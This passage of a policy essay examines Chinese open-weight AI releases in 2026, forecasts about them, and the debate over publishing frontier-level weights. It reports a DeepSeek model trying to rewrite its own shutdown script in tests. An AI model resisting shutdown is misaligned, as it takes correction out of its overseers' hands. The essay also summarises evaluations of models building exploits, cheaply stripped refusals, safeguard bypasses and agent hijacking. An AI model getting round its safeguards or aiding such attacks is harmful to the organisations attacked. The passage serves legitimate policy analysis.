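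This is plausible but calls for some caution, because Peng's own history of the company shows that Alibaba loses senior researchers for other reasons too. In 2022, before Qwen existed, Alibaba cut about 30% of the staff at its DAMO research institute and pushed it to break even. It lost an earlier Qwen technical lead, Zhou Chang, in early 2025, when Qwen was gaining momentum. Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, called friction between open source and business at Alibaba "pure speculation", though he added that it would be unusual if there had been none.

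### Peng's forecasts and what followed

Peng made several forecasts in the first days of March. In his post on Lin, he did not expect Alibaba to switch to closed models immediately, but thought it would "almost certainly invest less in open-source efforts". He expected DeepSeek to do the most to limit a wider retreat from open source, "at least for now". In *DeepSeek's Next Move*, Peng wrote that another shock like the one in early 2025 seemed "nearly impossible".

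Evidence against the forecast about Alibaba appeared within about five weeks. ChinaTalk reported that by early April, Alibaba had launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Zhipu had done the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Qwen3.6-Plus was a significant case because Peng had named its predecessor, Qwen3.5-Plus, as one of February's leading open models. Qwen3.7 was also proprietary, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site.

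ChinaTalk argued that the labs were closing their best models because they had run short of money. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor who helped Alibaba get started, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. The Chinese state had spent heavily on chips and little on labs. ChinaTalk expected weaker labs to keep releasing models to get attention. It also expected small open models to help with foreign sales and robotics, but it did not think any of this could pay for large data centres. It said that even an astonishing V4 would not change the other labs' finances.

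Later releases do not fit this account well. The newsletter China AI Dispatch pointed out that in the 16 days after ChinaTalk's post, DeepSeek released V4, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 and Tencent released a preview of Hunyuan 3, all with open weights. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 openly in June. In July, Moonshot published the weights of K3 and some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). These releases included flagship models, not just weaker ones meant to attract attention. Moonshot's sales and the $12 billion or more that DeepSeek was raising by October also weaken ChinaTalk's point about money.

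Alibaba then changed course, saying on 19 July that Qwen3.8 would be open. It launched the hosted version on 3 August and released the flagship's weights on 12 August as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. ifeng's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reported that Alibaba had never before opened a model from its top "Max" tier. Two days later it opened Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for far more users to run and, according to Yicai's *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8系列模型* (2026), outperforms the closed Qwen3.7-Plus.

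Peng was right that Alibaba would not abandon open models, but he did not foresee how soon it would start withholding important ones. His forecast of lower investment is harder to judge, because it is hard to tell from its releases how many staff and chips Alibaba gives to open work. But Alibaba has released its largest model openly for the first time, which a company winding down its open work would be unlikely to do.

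As Peng expected, DeepSeek released V4 openly, and Chinese labs have not generally retreated from open weights. In late November, People's Daily wrote that a growing number of Chinese companies had launched open models during the year. But DeepSeek's example did not persuade Alibaba, whose latest flagship was still closed nearly three months after V4 came out. The Strategist attributes Alibaba's change of mind to Xi Jinping's call for openness in Shanghai on 17 July. But Moonshot had unveiled K3 at almost exactly the same time and promised to release the weights, so competition explains the decision at least as well. If so, the mechanism was the one Peng described, with Moonshot in DeepSeek's place.

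Peng's forecast that there would be no second shock like the one in 2025 has held up fairly well. Moonshot's K3 came closest to causing one. By midday after the news, Zhipu's shares had fallen 21.9% and MiniMax's 13.8%, according to AskFuzz's summary of a Reuters report. These falls were much larger than those V4 caused in April, but they hit Moonshot's Chinese competitors, whereas the 2025 shock hit Nvidia. Peng had reasoned that with so many strong Chinese labs, no single release would stand out as R1 had. Before K3, Meituan and DeepSeek both had models with 1.6 trillion weights, and MiniMax was preparing one with 2.7 trillion, according to the Reuters text in Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

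### Selling a model and giving it away

The Strategist's July article predicted a mixture of open and closed models. Moonshot technicians told the writer, who visited China in May, that their research team favoured open source because of what it allowed them to build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. ByteDance already opens some models but keeps its best image and video generators closed. Official policy allows for both, since the chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the Shanghai conference praised open source but also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices".

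The prediction of a mixture came true, though it was so loose that it could hardly have failed. The labs have also found ways to combine the two approaches within a single model, such as selling access for a short time before releasing the weights. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot had released them. Alibaba waited nine days before releasing the weights of its Qwen3.8 flagship. Such a delay lets the developer sign up customers before other hosts can compete.

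Alibaba's hosted Qwen3.8-Max also has features for commercial use that the downloadable version lacks, according to ifeng. On Hugging Face, Qwen lists the flagship under its own licence rather than the permissive Apache 2.0 licence that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast at twice the price.

The size of the new flagships also helps their developers. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, more than two and a half times as many as K2.5, and about 104 billion of them are active for each token. Few customers can run such a model themselves, so most will rent access to it, and Moonshot can compete for their business if it has enough chips to serve them.

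## The dispute over releasing frontier-level weights

Peng treats a retreat from open weights as a loss. In his March post on Alibaba, he asks whether China's "open-source moment" is in danger, and in *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* he hopes the rapid pace of AI progress will continue. His three main posts don't discuss whether criminals could misuse a released model or whether people could lose control of one. He appears not to have taken a public position on these risks since then, so the arguments in this dispute come from other people.

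He wrote those posts before the question became pressing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which has similar capabilities, and said it would publish the weights.

### Restraint and release

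The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's refusals at a few thousand dollars of computing.

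Most of the evidence concerns hacking. On biology, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it shows weak safeguards but provides little evidence of how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

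There is also some evidence on loss of control. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The higher figure is more relevant to open weights, because people who download them do not get the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers.

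Supporters of release point out that outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran a wide range of tests on its own servers. It could run only a few tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the weights came out, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI acknowledges that some safety research also needs the weights.

Open weights help defenders too. A bank can use a downloaded model to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company. Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview had helped its chosen partners find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but most organisations were not partners. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity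 Gains*. Registration keeps some criminals out, but it also lets two companies decide who may use these models, whereas anyone can download open weights.

These benefits are real, but many do not require the newest, most capable model. A company summarising confidential documents can use an older one. The argument for releasing frontier-level weights has to rest mainly on uses that need that level of ability, and defensive security is probably the best example.

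### What attackers gain

A release increases the danger only if it gives attackers something they could not already get. The tests of Kimi K3 are useful here because GLM-5.2 had already been free to download for a month when Moonshot unveiled K3.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

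The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of theirs.

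The simulated network has no defenders and contains an attack route its designers built in, so these results do not mean K3 could break into a well-run bank. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

K3 therefore gave attackers a noticeable but limited improvement over GLM-5.2. Keeping its weights private would have achieved little by itself, because the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the tests. With private weights, Moonshot could have banned users or withdrawn the model, but only if it had noticed misuse.

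The American models' scores can also overstate how much they would help an attacker, because the testers switched off the outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker may get more practical help from a weaker open model that complies than from a stronger closed one that refuses.

GLM-5.3 is considerably more useful to attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that it could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and was testing its own safeguards, so the comparison calls for some caution. But CAISI, in the newest official assessment (17 September),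 ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, less than half as many as GLM-5, so more people can run it.

Comparing each model only with the previous open one can hide the total change. GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3 came out between mid-June and the end of August. Someone could have defended each as a modest step beyond what was already available, but by September anyone could download a model with abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

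Attackers seem to be using open models. The House committees cite public reports of breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source network security testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows that open models can be useful in a real attack, but not that the attacker would have failed without one.

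### How long defenders have

If open models reliably trail closed ones, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. Estimates of the lag range from three to eight months, partly because they measure different things.

In February, Peng put the new Chinese flagships three months behind the top American models in general ability. His subtitle pairs GLM-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. CAISI, which tested DeepSeek's V4 in April, put it eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

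| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Peng, February 2026 | 3 months | Chinese flagships and top American models, overall |
| DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | Overall ability, by the company's own assessment |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 7 months | Overall ability |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | Combined score on CAISI's tests |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Combined score on CAISI's tests |
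| Nathan Lambert, after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months | Overall ability |
| UK AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | Hacking ability only |

Developers tend to rate their own models higher than outside testers do. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself and that had not leaked into training data.

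Defenders need to know the gap in hacking ability, which can be smaller or larger than the overall gap. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the American models overall but only four months behind in hacking. Lambert thought Kimi K3 was close to the American models overall, but it was far behind them at building exploits.

UK AISI's estimate is more useful because it covers only hacking. UK AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and a model nearly seven months older on the network attack. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April.

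If Anthropic's comparison is right, Zhipu needed less than five months, roughly what UK AISI's earlier measurements would have suggested. That leaves defenders little time, because once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. The price of running the models will not hold attackers back for long either. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

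### Deciding model by model

Some developers and researchers would judge each model on its tested abilities instead of allowing or forbidding all releases. Zhipu took a limited version of this approach with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It worked with vetted security partners during the delay, then released the model under an MIT licence. Two weeks may be enough to warn software companies, but it is much shorter than the four to seven months by which open models had been trailing.

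DeepSeek published a more detailed policy on 3 December. It considers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately, because a model that is mediocre overall may still be dangerous in one area. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the rules depend on how the model compares with others in each area:

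| The new model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| At or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's "red lines", mitigation and approval by its ethics committee |
| At or above the closed frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

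DeepSeek will turn off its server-side safeguards when it tests every model it plans to release, since people who download the weights will not have them. It approves hosted services separately, so it may offer a model through its API and keep the weights private.

The policy reflects the idea that a model adds little danger if it is weaker than one already available. But a less careful competitor can change which models meet that test by releasing a stronger one. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, DeepSeek could use its standard procedure to release a model that is almost as good at hacking.

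Much also depends on DeepSeek's judgement. ChinaTechNews points out that the company sets no fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full safety analyses for the most capable models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from management, product and operations as well as safety and legal. In the Yicai article *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubted whether companies would keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicted with commercial interests. The policy is only days old, so DeepSeek has yet to show what it will do when a popular model fails.

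An article in Just Security proposes a public standard instead. The US government and American developers would write tests for weaknesses such as hidden backdoors and agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in an email or document to take over an AI agent. Any model that passed would count as safe, whether Chinese or American, open or closed. The article predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Results would probably vary by test, however. GLM-5.2, for example, resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. The tests would also measure whether a model is safe for its user more than what a criminal could do with it.

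### Distillation

American labs also accuse Chinese labs of copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *DeepSeek's Next Move*, Peng reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in February and that Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "distillation attacks". He adds that both accusations drew a backlash because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their peers face lawsuits over copyright and training data themselves. Peng does not say in the piece whether he thinks the accusations are true.

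Critics have pointed out an inconsistency, but that doesn't refute the accusation, because an American lab may have misused authors' work and also be the victim of a rival that broke its terms of service.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The House committees later wrote that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic place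 restrictions on using it to build competing models.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Kimi K3 tests suggest it has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results at hacking. This is plausible, because a model trained this way can learn only from the answers its developer collects, and American labs block many requests for exploits.

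Whether a lab copied another company's model is a separate question from whether releasing the weights is safe. A distilled model could be harmless, and keeping its weights private would not undo the copying. Preventing distillation would not make released models any easier to control, and a lab could still train a dangerous one entirely on its own data. Distillation bears on safety mainly through timing. If it speeds up Chinese labs and American companies found a way to prevent it, defenders would have longer to prepare.

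### What governments may do

Kimi K3 set off a "regulatory storm" in the United States, according to The Wire China's *The Moonshot Moment* (2026). The White House had already created what amounts to compulsory approval for frontier models after Mythos Preview, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But an American approval requirement cannot stop a company in Beijing from posting weights online. Hall (2026) makes a similar point about safeguards that depend on the developer's control in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

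The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which the government spent billions of dollars removing from American networks. They warn that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it and sell it under another name. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, tracking which models companies use, sharing information about threats and penalizing those who extract data illicitly.

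Restrictions on American companies could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the risk of hidden flaws, but they would do little about criminals abroad, who would ignore them. Sanctions on a lab might discourage later releases but cannot recall a model already public. They could also hurt American defenders and businesses that use the models legitimately, unless American labs offered something comparable. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of betting on frontier models may be losing ground to the cheaper, open alternative.

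Beijing has more direct control over the labs. It has had reasons to allow releases, since open models spread Chinese technology at home and abroad, and a model well behind the American frontier probably seemed unlikely to create new dangers. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought regulation might soon change as Chinese models caught up. That month Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. ChinaTalk asked whether Chinese leaders would panic, as it thought Washington had, once a Chinese lab matched Mythos. GLM-5.3 came close to matching it, and Zhipu was still able to publish the weights. The government could change its mind if someone used a Chinese model in a serious attack on Chinese companies, or if China gained a clear lead that the government did not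 want to share.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign use through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

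Existing open models therefore appear to be safe from the new rules, but a new flagship may not be, because it is not yet public when a lab decides to release it. If the final rules treat posting its weights as an export, the ministry could review or refuse the release, even under simplified licensing. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft has not stopped major releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about three weeks after the draft appeared.
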